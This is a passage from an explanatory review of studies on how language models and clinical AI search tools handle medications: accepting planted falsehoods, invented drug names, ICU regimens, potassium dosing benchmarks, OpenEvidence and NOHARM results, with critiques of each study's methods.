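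Another part of the study gives better evidence that wording matters, because the team kept the claim the same and changed the sentence that introduced it. The models accepted the claim more often when the prompt said that a senior clinician with extensive experience had confirmed it. They accepted it almost 20 percentage points less often when the prompt said that many people supported it, perhaps because they had learned that popular health claims are often myths. An authoritative phrase therefore does make a model more likely to accept a falsehood, but probably by less than the gap between 46.1 and 8.9 percent suggests.

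Acceptance rates also varied widely between models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45 percent of the false statements on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25 percent. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

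GPT-4o's 10.6 percent is far lower than its 53 percent in the 2025 experiment. The falsehoods were different, which may explain some of the drop, but so was the task. The 2026 prompt asked the models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, whereas in 2025 they received a case with no hint that anything in it was wrong. A doctor's request for a treatment plan is like the 2025 task. Having the model check the note for errors before it writes the plan might therefore help, though neither study tested that sequence.

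### Drugs that don't exist

Two research groups have planted invented drugs, which makes the method more relevant to medication errors. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize fabricated medications. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models mistook the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for real drugs.

Mo and colleagues invented fake drug names more systematically. Many drug names end in a standard suffix that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins like ampicillin and amoxicillin. The researchers attached real suffixes to meaningless stems to make names such as "dimicillin," and for comparison made names with no real suffix, such as "dimiglimto." They asked ten models questions like "Is dimicillin effective for treating this infection?" and used another model to judge whether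 each answer treated the drug as real.

The models treated fake names with a real drug suffix, like dimicillin, as real more often than names without one, like dimiglimto, and described dimicillin as an antibiotic. Two small medical models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, performed worst and often accepted even the names without a real suffix. On a multiple-choice version that included "non-existent drug" as an option, larger models were more likely than small ones to pick the definition that fitted the suffix, possibly because they had learned the suffixes better. When Mo and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step, they accepted fewer fake drugs but also recognized slightly fewer real ones.

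Guessing a drug's class from its suffix often works. A pharmacist who saw "dimicillin" would also think of penicillin, but would then look it up. Drugs in the same class can differ in dose, and Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another with the same suffix. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) summarizes the results for Olmo 3, the institute's own model. For 51 to 59 percent of the real drugs tested, the model showed little sign of having any information specific to the drug. The version tested is small, and the leading models surely have more of this information.

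### Whether newer models do better

There is little evidence on the models of 2026. Allaf and Ozcan tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, in May and June of that year. Mo and colleagues included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, which are newer but are smaller versions of their makers' best models. None of these tests repeats the Mount Sinai cases on the leading systems of late 2026, so the 50 to 82 percent range shouldn't be read as a current error rate.

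A test in microbiology suggests that newer models can do much better. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models to classify 200 microbes with invented names and told them they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" for 97.5 percent of the names, while the worst model, a small version of Llama 3.2, did so for 8 percent. The prompt made it easy to decline, and a list of species names is simpler than a patient's notes, so GPT-5 might do worse on a case like the one with neurostatin.

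### What real notes get wrong

One objection to all these experiments is that real notes seldom contain invented diseases or tests, such as serum neurostatin. Omar and colleagues call their method an adversarial attack, and few doctors deliberately try to mislead their own software. Allaf and Ozcan state that their questions are a stress test and that the resulting rates don't measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

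Invented diseases occasionally get into circulation. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania, which she discussed on Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. A paper about it appeared on March 15, 2024, and thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy." By April 13, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition," according to KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026). A doctor who copied that answer into a chart would have put an invented disease in a real clinical note, though this must be very rare.

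Real notes contain plenty of ordinary errors. Clinicians copy old text forward, drug lists go out of date and people mistype names. Writing about the second Mount Sinai study, HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, warns that models used to summarize records may amplify mistakes introduced by people or earlier AI tools. Neither Mount Sinai study measured how common such mistakes are, which greatly affects how many a model would accept. For example, if one note in 10,000 contained a nonexistent term and a model accepted two-thirds of them, it would accept less than one falsehood per 10,000 notes. If one note in 20 listed a wrong drug and the model accepted half of those, it would accept 250 per 10,000 notes.

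Models also misread correct drug names in documents where no one has planted false details. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), which used real patient records in England, found three cases in which a model mistook Monomil XL, a real brand of heart medicine, for a different drug. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on outpatient prescriptions from India. Over about 600 readings each, the models made between 446 and 600 false entries about medicines. Most often, the model gave the wrong active ingredient for a real product. The prescriptions never state the active ingredient, so the models had to work it out from what was on the page, and they seldom left it blank when they couldn't identify it.

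The objection is right about how often invented terms occur, but ordinary notes still aren't safe. Some ordinary errors are harder to detect than an invented term like neurostatin. A model could in principle notice that no medical text mentions a neurostatin test. But if a patient stopped warfarin last year and the old entry is still on the drug list, the note contains a real drug at a sensible dose. Warning the model in the prompt that the note may contain inaccuracies doesn't help it find this error, because the entry looks normal. Someone has to check the pharmacy's dispensing record or ask the patient.

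## Drug regimens and potassium doses for hospital patients

A model can also choose the wrong drug or dose even when the patient's notes are accurate. Intensive care is a good test of this, because one patient may need more than fifteen drugs at once and the right doses change with the day's blood results. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), a pilot study in *Frontiers in Pharmacology*, Chase, Most and colleagues asked four models to write complete drug regimens for such patients.

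In the fall of 2023, researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 on eight cases written by critical care clinicians. Each case included a history, laboratory results and a list of current drugs. The researchers gave each model one case with its correct drug list as an example, then asked it to write an updated list for each of the other seven. Seven critical care pharmacists, who didn't know which model had written which list, marked each drug "continue" or "discontinue" and gave a reason. They also noted whether each regimen contained anything life-threatening.

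| Model | Drugs the pharmacists would continue | Median errors per regimen | Median overt errors in all seven regimens | Reviews that found a life-threatening recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.3 percent | 4.1 | 1 | 8 of 49 (16.3 percent) |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 percent | 4.6 | 2 | 19 of 49 (38.8 percent) |
| Llama 2 | 55.0 percent | 6.9 | 3 | 14 of 49 (28.6 percent) |
| Claude 2 | 54.6 percent | 4.9 | 4 | 28 of 49 (57.1 percent) |

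### What the pharmacists counted as an error

Most of the 4.1 to 6.9 errors per regimen were not dangerous. The median pharmacist found 29 errors in GPT-4's seven regimens, and only one was what the study calls an overt error. The largest category, "therapy optimization," covers drugs that were not ideal but would not necessarily harm anyone, such as a blood pressure drug taken twice a day when a once-daily one would do. The next largest category was drugs included for no clear reason. The usual definition of a medication error covers unneeded drugs but hardly extends to slightly less convenient ones.

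The life-threatening percentages are shares of reviews, not of regimens as the abstract states. Seven pharmacists each reviewed seven regimens per model, for a total of 49 reviews per model. At least one pharmacist found a life-threatening recommendation in each of GPT-3.5's regimens, but on average fewer than three of the seven pharmacists did. Whether GPT-3.5's regimens count as all dangerous or mostly safe therefore depends on how many pharmacists must agree.

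The study also lacks a human comparison. The pharmacists reviewed no regimens written by a colleague, so we can't tell how many "errors" they would have found in one. They couldn't favor one model over another, but they knew that a model had written every regimen. Their initials in the 2024 preprint, by Xu, Most and colleagues, match those of seven authors.

Chase and colleagues did not count invented facts separately from poor choices. Their form asked why a drug should be stopped, so it also had no category for drugs the model had left out. In the preprint, the pharmacists recorded 16 overt errors for GPT-3.5 but 19 reviews with a life-threatening recommendation. They must have had another reason for rating at least three of those reviews life-threatening, possibly an omission.

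In the study's clearest example of a dangerous answer, one model recommended 250 mL of 23.4 percent salt solution for a patient with high pressure inside the skull. The usual dose is 30 mL, which contains 120 milliequivalents (mEq) of sodium, while 250 mL would contain about 1,000. Doctors commonly give 250 mL of a 3 percent solution, so the model may have combined the volume of one product with the strength of the other. The dose is clearly wrong, and an intensive care pharmacist would probably stop it, but physicians in experiments have often followed wrong advice from AI.

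### One patient, drug by drug

Chase and colleagues share the models' full regimens only on request, but the preprint includes the cases and the pharmacists' answers. The fifth case is a 47-year-old, 75-kilogram woman with advanced liver disease who is in shock and on a ventilator. Her kidneys are failing, and a culture from her lungs has grown *Staphylococcus aureus*, probably a strain that resists many antibiotics (MRSA).

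| Drug | Order in her chart | Pharmacists' answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine (raises blood pressure) | 30 mcg a minute | Keep | She is still in shock |
| Vasopressin (raises blood pressure) | None | Add 0.03 units a minute | Reduces her need for norepinephrine |
| Hydrocortisone (steroid) | None | Add 50 mg every 6 hours | Shock persists despite enough fluid |
| Cefepime (antibiotic) | 2 g every 8 hours | 1 g every 24 hours | Her kidneys clear it slowly |
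| Daptomycin (antibiotic) | 500 mg every 48 hours | Replace with vancomycin | A substance in the lungs inactivates it |
| Propofol (sedative) | 20 mcg per kg a minute | Leave out | None given, but she is deeply sedated |
| Pain relief | None | Acetaminophen, with opioids as needed | Scheduled pain control |

A model could make several errors here without inventing anything. If it copied the cefepime order, she would get 6 g a day instead of 1 g. Too much cefepime can damage the nervous system, and staff might not notice this in a sedated patient. If the model kept daptomycin, the dose would be sensible, but the drug would not treat her pneumonia.

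GPT-3.5 recognized that a patient had sepsis and recommended 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, or 2,250 mL in total. This dose follows guidelines, but her chart showed that she had already received 3,000 mL and no longer needed the fluid.

Chase and colleagues noticed that the models tended to continue whatever drugs were on the patient's current list. This makes the share of drugs "continued" a doubtful measure of skill. In the sixth case, a man with a head injury, the pharmacists kept 16 of his 18 current orders unchanged. A model that copied his chart would score about 89 percent, and GPT-4's median score was 86.7 percent. For the woman in shock, the pharmacists kept only norepinephrine unchanged, and GPT-4 scored 44.4 percent.

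The pharmacists' answers have flaws too. The preprint lists the head-injury patient's enoxaparin as 40 g instead of 40 mg and gives the woman's target vancomycin level in milligrams per milliliter, so both figures are a thousand times too high. The answer for her case includes 3 g of acetaminophen a day, although many clinicians would stop at 2 g in a patient with advanced liver disease. The seven cases describe only five people, two of whom appear twice with changes. The study is good evidence that the models of 2023 could not safely write an intensive care regimen alone, but its percentages are rough.

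### Newer models on real prescriptions

All four models are now more than three years old. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them newer, on 1,547 questions drawn from the hospital records of 584 US patients. Each question describes a patient up to the moment of a real prescription. The model must then pick the drugs the doctors ordered, with dose and route, from a list that also contains five wrong options. The wrong options would suit a slightly different patient, such as one without a penicillin allergy.

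GPT-5 picked exactly the right set of drugs in 48.7 percent of questions, compared with 21.7 percent for GPT-4o. The abstract gives the best result as 46.1 percent, but that is the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on a different measure. On average, about 80 percent of GPT-5's picks were right, and they included 69 percent of the drugs the doctors had ordered. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed fewer drugs than GPT-5 but added more wrong ones.

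Missing one drug out of seven fails the whole question, and the answer key is what the patient's doctors did, which wasn't necessarily the only good choice. A score of 48.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that half the answers were unsafe. Without doctors' scores on the same questions, it's hard to know how far the models are behind doctors.

GPT-5.4 overlooked a stated fact when it picked enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. It failed to draw a conclusion when it picked intravenous magnesium for a patient whose blood tests showed that the kidneys could not clear it properly. Errors of the first kind seem easier to fix. Two smaller Gemini models chose a drug on the patient's allergy list 137 times between them, and 117 of those errors disappeared when Chen and colleagues repeated the list at the end of the question. A hospital could easily arrange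 its prompts this way.

Every option in this test is a real drug at a realistic dose, so all the errors are wrong choices or omissions. The test can't show how often a model would invent a drug or a dose if it had to write the order itself.

### Why potassium needs more than one rule

Hospitals give potassium every day to patients whose blood level is low. The dose matters because too much potassium can stop the heart, and executioners have used it in lethal injections. Normal blood contains roughly 3.5 to 5 mEq of potassium per liter.

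Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBench*, built a simulated medical record in which a model looks up results and places orders. One kind of task asks the model to check a patient's potassium and, if it is low, to order a replacement by this rule:

dose by mouth in mEq = 10 × (3.5 − blood potassium) ÷ 0.1.

The rule considers only the blood level. The third case in the regimen pilot shows what it misses. He is a 31-year-old man on dialysis and a ventilator, with a potassium of 3.6. The rule gives him nothing, and the pharmacists' answer contains no potassium either. Suppose that his level falls to 3.1 the next day. The rule now gives 10 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 mEq, which would be an ordinary dose for someone with healthy kidneys. For him, a doctor would have to consider several other things:

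1. **Kidney function.** Healthy kidneys remove surplus potassium within hours. His remove very little, so an excess stays in his body until the next dialysis. The doctor might halve the dose to 20 mEq, or give none.
2. **The cause.** His blood is strongly alkaline, with a pH of 7.64, and this moves potassium from the blood into the cells. As the pH returns to normal, his level may rise without treatment. He also takes losartan, which raises potassium.
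3. **Route.** A man on a ventilator can't swallow tablets. He needs liquid potassium through a feeding tube or an infusion into a vein, which acts faster and is more dangerous.
4. **Infusion rate.** A common limit for an ordinary vein is 10 mEq an hour, so 20 mEq would take two hours. If a nurse instead injected 40 mEq at once and it mixed only with his 3 liters or so of blood plasma, his level would rise by 40 ÷ 3, or about 13, to 16 mEq per liter. That would very probably kill him. Over several hours, most of the potassium has time to move into his cells.
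5. **Follow-up.** Someone has to measure his potassium again before he gets any more.

The numbers are illustrative, and hospital protocols differ. But under its rule, the benchmark would pass a model that ordered 40 mEq by mouth for this man and fail one that accounted for his dialysis and ordered 20 mEq.

Jiang and colleagues set out to test whether a model could operate a record system and follow a hospital's written instructions. The best model in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed only 69.67 percent of the 300 tasks. Failure on these tasks is informative, but success is much weaker evidence that a model can dose potassium safely.

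Researchers still use such tasks. In *MedicalRSI* (2026), a small model had to check a patient's potassium and order an ECG and a repeat test if the level was above 5.5. Written instructions raised its success from seven to nine out of ten. *ART* (2026) uses a similar single threshold for magnesium. In its printed example, a model correctly answers that a patient with a level of 1.8 needs no replacement, but the benchmark marks the answer incorrect, presumably because the model wrote a sentence instead of the expected values.

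### GPT-5 on twenty potassium cases

*Don't stop the heart*, a preprint from June 2026, describes a test meant to be closer to clinical practice than the single rule. A panel of clinicians wrote a potassium dosing guideline and 20 cases. The researchers gave each case to GPT-5-chat three times with the guideline and three times without it. They asked the model for the target level, dose, route, how often to repeat the blood test, and what else to do at the same time, such as correcting another problem. They also asked how confident it was and how complex the case was.

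Without the guideline, the model made 165 errors and was 45 percent accurate. With the guideline, errors fell to 104 and accuracy rose to 65 percent. These figures are consistent with 300 graded answers, five for each of 60 runs. Scores for potential harm also fell but remained considerable. The most frequent errors concerned the dose and the other treatments. Dose errors are more worrying because even a small mistake can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

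The model gave every response with high confidence, although it classified about four in five cases as highly complex. Between 35 and 55 percent of the responses were wrong, so a doctor could not have used the model's stated confidence to identify the errors.

The improvement probably overstates how much the guideline helped the model reason. The same panel wrote the guideline and the correct answers, so the guideline gave the model the panel's preferences as well as the pharmacology. When 54 outside clinicians reviewed the cases, they agreed at least somewhat with the recommended management only 66.8 percent of the time. Some of the model's 104 remaining errors may therefore be choices that a competent doctor would also make.

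The reported accuracy measures agreement with the panel, so a made-up infusion limit and a defensible but different target level both count as errors. The harm scores help separate serious errors from minor ones, but not inventions from poor judgment. GPT-5-chat is also no longer one of OpenAI's leading models. The result suggests that a written protocol helps but isn't enough by itself.

### Products that don't exist

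In *Large language models management of medications* (2025), Henry, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o three tasks that a pharmacist would consider basic and counted its hallucinations. In the first task, they named 290 drugs one at a time and asked for every formulation sold in the United States, such as a 200 mg tablet or a 2 percent cream. The model's list was completely right for 49 percent of the drugs according to the abstract, but for 138 of 290, or 47.6 percent, according to the results section.

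The model listed 2,057 formulations, including 330 that don't exist, and left out 358 that do. The median drug had no invented formulations, so most of them came from a minority of drugs. The study's overall accuracy of 65.6 percent looks too low. It seems to come from subtracting the 358 omissions from the model's list, though they were never on it. By the study's counts, about 1,727 of the 2,057 listed formulations, or 84 percent, were real.

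An invented tablet strength is usually less dangerous than the wrong dosing schedule for a real product. The pharmacy can't dispense a tablet that nobody makes, so someone will have to call the doctor. If the product exists, the pharmacy may fill the order without noticing that the schedule is wrong.

The second task produced errors of both kinds. GPT-4o wrote full orders for 38 drugs, with no information about a patient. Two pharmacists found drug errors in six of them, and 25 had no errors or unsuitable abbreviations at all. One of the abbreviations, "QIDAC," was an invention that would mean four times a day with meals. Henry, Xu and colleagues group the six drug errors together, but they differ in kind:

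| GPT-4o's order | Problem | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Diphenoxylate/atropine 5 mg/0.05 mg, one tablet as needed | Each tablet contains half that amount, and the order doesn't mention diarrhea | Invented strength and omission |
| Bupropion 150 mg twice a day | Only a slow-release version comes as a 150 mg tablet | Invented strength, or omission of "sustained release" |
| Diltiazem 60 mg twice a day | The ordinary tablet needs four doses a day | Wrong schedule, or omission of "extended release" |
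| Hydralazine 25 mg twice a day | The pharmacists expected three or four doses a day | Wrong schedule |
| Latanoprost, one drop at night | No strength | Omission |
| Fluticasone/salmeterol, one puff | Patients inhale this powder, so the order should say "inhalation" | Wording |

The last error would probably harm nobody. The hydralazine order is the hardest to catch because the drug, tablet and dose are all real and only the number of doses is too low.

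For the third task, the researchers gave GPT-4o 83 lists of three to six drugs and asked whether any two drugs on each list interact. They asked about each list five times, then five more times with a version of the model that could search the web once. Average accuracy was 54.7 percent without search and 69.2 percent with it. The version with search found many real interactions that the version without it missed, especially those that call for monitoring rather than a change of drug.

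The search version also reported interactions that weren't there. On the 24 lists without an interaction, the median share of correct answers was 100 percent for the plain model and 40 percent for the search version. The plain model was right all five times on 15 of these lists, and the search version on only two. Some of these false alarms may come from disagreement between sources, since the answer key came from one commercial database and a web page may list an interaction that the database doesn't. But a doctor who used the search version would often get a warning about a harmless combination, as with older interaction alerts.

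## OpenEvidence and other AI search tools for doctors

GPT-4o found more of the real drug interactions when it could search the web, but it also raised more false alarms. Several companies now offer doctors tools that search before they answer and draw mainly on medical sources. The best known in the United States is OpenEvidence. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, describes it as a free, ad-funded search engine that takes its answers from peer-reviewed journals. The company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Its rivals include Ask, from the physicians' networking company Doximity, and UpToDate Expert AI, an AI version of a reference work that hospitals have long used.

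### From a question to a cited answer

In an invented example, a doctor asks for the dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent strokes in an 82-year-old woman. She has an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation and weighs 55 kilograms. A retrieval tool handles the question in roughly four steps:

1. It turns the question into a search and ranks passages from papers, guidelines and drug labels.
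2. It gives the top passages to a language model along with the question.
3. The model writes an answer and attaches citations.
4. The doctor reads the answer and can open the sources.

The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The label halves it for patients who have at least two of three features: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a raised creatinine level, which suggests weak kidneys. This woman has the first two, so she should take 2.5 mg twice a day. If the search finds the usual dose but misses the exception, the model may well write 5 mg. If the search finds the passage on treating a new clot, which gives 10 mg twice a day for the first week, she could get four times the right dose. In either case, the citation would lead to a real, current document that contains the number in the answer.

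OpenEvidence marks references that are highly relevant, new or from a top journal, as its *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains. A marked study can still describe patients quite unlike the patient the doctor is asking about.

Reference material helps with drug questions, but less with harder ones. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compares how well AMIE, a medical model from Google, and primary care physicians answer medication questions with and without references. On the easier questions, references raised AMIE's accuracy from 52.8 to 73.8 percent and the physicians' from 46.6 to 67.4 percent. On questions that pharmacists considered harder, AMIE's accuracy rose only from 50.6 to 57.9 percent and the physicians' from 41.5 to 47.8 percent. Harder questions presumably require more judgment about how a rule applies to a patient, which neither a doctor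 nor a model can look up.

OpenEvidence seems to rarely invent references, once a common fault of language models. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 references in the answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations, but its accuracy varied in complex cases.

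The number of references also makes answers slow to check. The tool gave about 33 per answer, so a doctor who spent one minute on each would need more than half an hour. Yet US regulation relies on this kind of checking. Lazarus reports that the Food and Drug Administration gave AI decision support more freedom in January 2026, as long as doctors can independently check the reasoning.

### The Wisconsin cases

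Jessica Bergsbaken and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined how OpenEvidence can give a wrong answer from a genuine source. Their 2026 paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* reviews earlier research on the tool and adds drug questions they asked it themselves. According to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, the tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarizing research that did not apply.

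The wrong dose is the easier error to catch because a pharmacist can compare one number with the drug's label in about a minute. A hospital's older alert software might also stop the order.

The miscarriage error is harder to catch, because every sentence in the answer can be true of the study it cites. Suppose a doctor asks which drug will help a woman who has already passed most of the pregnancy tissue. The tool might accurately summarize a trial that reported a high success rate in women who had not yet begun to bleed. But the doctor needs a trial in women like her patient, or a statement that nobody has run one. She will discover the mismatch only if she opens the paper and reads which patients took part.

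Researchers have largely overlooked errors in how OpenEvidence summarizes its sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from a group of Wisconsin health librarians. Counting fabricated references, as Lotan and colleagues did, can't reveal such errors.

Two cases show that a tool can make a serious drug error even when it answers from medical literature, but they can't establish how often this happens. The researchers chose the questions, and pharmacists looking for weaknesses will probably find them faster than doctors with routine questions. The tool has also changed. On September 8, 2026, the day the school publicized the paper, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company had introduced three new models for clinicians. The perfect score was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Exam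 questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a tool will pick a study that fits the patient.

Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes two small studies of error rates on drug questions. In one, Surbaugh and Moeller asked four tools how to start long-acting antipsychotic injections and what to do when a patient misses one. OpenEvidence was 95 percent accurate, with one wrong answer, and ChatGPT was 40 percent accurate. Most of the tools' errors concerned missed doses. One error at 95 percent accuracy implies 20 questions. With so few, OpenEvidence's true error rate on such questions could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 25 percent.

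Ipema and colleagues tested five chatbots on 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered. OpenEvidence scored highest, averaging 17.82 points out of 25, compared with 15.72 for ChatGPT. The pharmacists' answers scored significantly higher than any chatbot's. This is a demanding comparison because answering such questions is these pharmacists' job, and a doctor on a ward round may not have one to call. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools "in tandem with other resources."

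### One hundred consultations

A much larger test, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), measures harmful medical advice in general. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions built it and describe it in the preprint *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The preprint's figures differ between versions, and those given here are from the mid-2026 version unless another source is named.

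The cases began as messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice about patients. Physicians chose ten cases in each of ten specialties and changed details to protect the patients' privacy. Each of the 100 cases has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the advice.

Language models suggested actions a doctor might take, such as starting the antibiotic nitrofurantoin at 100 mg twice a day for five days. After the researchers merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action on a scale from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

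In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a cancer drug given by infusion. She wanted to continue, and her doctor asked whether she could. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, though nothing in it is invented.

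Between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system. If the doctor had done nothing, the figure would have been 37 percent. The four clinical search tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, give rates for named general models from the paper's fourth version. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of these, at 8.9 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at 24.5 percent.

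Klaus and MacCarthy go too far in treating these numbers as the rate at which AI medical advice could cause severe harm. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the scoring assumes that someone treats the answer as complete and follows it. Wu and colleagues themselves warn against reading the rates as real-world event rates.

### What the answers left out

Across all the systems, 76.6 percent of harmful errors were omissions, according to Lazarus. In the mid-2026 paper, omissions made up more than 80 percent of severe errors. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, told Lazarus that omissions should be as close to zero as possible. Topol co-chairs PeerCheck, the program in which physicians review Doximity's AI answers.

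Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, so these percentages don't mean that models mostly forget drugs. The language model that graded the answers also often scored an action as missing if an answer implied it without stating it. But some omissions of follow-up are still medication errors, such as starting warfarin without a plan for blood tests.

NOHARM is a weak test of doses. It weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24, and gives half credit for the right drug at a different dose. Imagine a case with three necessary actions: a drug (weight 24), a blood test (8) and some counseling (1). A model names the drug at the wrong dose, orders the test and forgets the counseling. The share of necessary care it covers is

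(0.5 × 24 + 8) ÷ (24 + 8 + 1) = 20 ÷ 33, or 61 percent.

The share would be 97 percent with the right dose. But a slightly wrong dose and one ten times too high would both give a share of 61 percent, unless the physicians had separately listed the overdose as a harmful action. The final score combines this share with a measure of how many of the model's recommendations were appropriate.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. The researchers calculated that adding every suggestion to the physicians' own plans would have produced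 higher scores than either the physicians or the model achieved. In this study, ignoring the AI's suggestions therefore lowered physicians' scores more than following its mistakes would have. A scoring system that penalizes omissions heavily will tend to favor that result, since adding suggestions makes a plan more complete.

### OpenEvidence's objection to a retest

Doximity's Ask ranked first in NOHARM, as Lazarus reports, and OpenEvidence disputed the accuracy of its score. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, objected that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for retests. He added that the study had not been peer reviewed.

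The objection seems to refer to a part of NOHARM in which people typed the 100 basic cases into clinical products. Wu and colleagues report that one system, which they do not name there, was being updated and that a repeat was requested. They show both results.

Nadler has a reasonable point about method. A language model doesn't ordinarily remember one user's questions when it answers another, but the company running it may keep logs. After a first attempt, its engineers could in principle read the cases and prepare better answers. The researchers checked for cheating by comparing scores on the 30 percent of cases they had published with scores on the rest. That comparison would miss this kind of preparation, because a first attempt exposes all 100 cases.

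Nothing suggests that Doximity did this, and the logs would have contained the questions but not the scoring guide. A reader who distrusts the second result can use the first. The clinical search tools did not differ significantly in the automated tests, so first place is weak evidence that one tool is better than the others.

On July 20, nine days before Lazarus's article, OpenEvidence (2026) issued a press release promoting what appears to be the same study. It said that physicians in an "independent Stanford-Harvard study" had chosen its tool over all other AI chatbots combined. That result concerns popularity rather than safety, but Nadler's complaint about peer review would apply equally to it.

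### General models ahead in *Nature Medicine*

A peer-reviewed comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 reached nearly the opposite conclusion about search tools. Researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores:

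| System | US medical licensing questions | Open-ended medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6 percent | 88.0 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 percent | 79.3 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6 percent | 77.0 percent |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 percent | 62.6 percent |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 percent | 61.3 percent |

The general models also did better on 100 real questions from physicians, which graders scored for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

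The first two tests may favor general models, because their training text probably includes many exam questions and OpenAI created HealthBench, the source of the medical conversations. The 100 physician questions are therefore the most interesting part for a doctor. OpenEvidence called the data "contaminated," partly because the researchers had not released those questions. That is an odd reason, since keeping questions private is the usual way to prevent contamination, though it does stop the company from checking the grading.

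The conflict with NOHARM may come from differences between the tests. NOHARM gives heavy weight to actions that prevent severe harm, and it tested somewhat newer models. Clinical products in NOHARM also scored lower when people typed in the cases by hand than when software submitted them. Asking for complete answers helped general models but made the clinical search tools perform worse, so the choice of prompt can favor one kind of system over the other.

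The *Nature Medicine* results are weak evidence about drug questions, because medications were only one of several topics among the 100 physician questions. If a fifth of the questions were about medications, each system would have answered about 20 of them, too few to measure how often it gives a dangerous dose. In contrast to those results, OpenEvidence did far better than ChatGPT in the small study of antipsychotic injections. Paola (2026), in *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info*, reports on research in which two general chatbots, Copilot and Gemini, gave "typically suboptimal" answers to clinical questions about medicines, although most of the answers carried a low risk of harm.

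A doctor therefore shouldn't choose a dosing tool by its exam score. A strong general model may reason better about a complicated patient, but a search tool is more likely to retrieve the current label. For the apixaban patient, the tool must have the label's exception and recognize that she meets two of its conditions.

### Checking the dose separately

Doximity now offers a tool that verifies doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the tool outperformed general AI models in research the company published in October 2026. Doximity had a commercial reason to show that its competitors' doses were unreliable, but it may still be right, since independent tests have also found dosing errors in general models. The results of a dosing test also depend heavily on where the correct answers come from. If a company takes them from the same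 database that its product consults, the product will score well almost automatically.

A typical database check treats the model's answer as a claim to test. For an 80-kilogram patient with a clot and severely impaired kidneys, suppose a model recommends 80 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours:

1. Software extracts the drug, dose, route and frequency from the answer.
2. It matches the drug name to an entry in a database that pharmacists maintain.
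3. It uses the patient's age, weight, kidney function and diagnosis to select the right rule, which here is 1 mg per kilogram every 24 hours.
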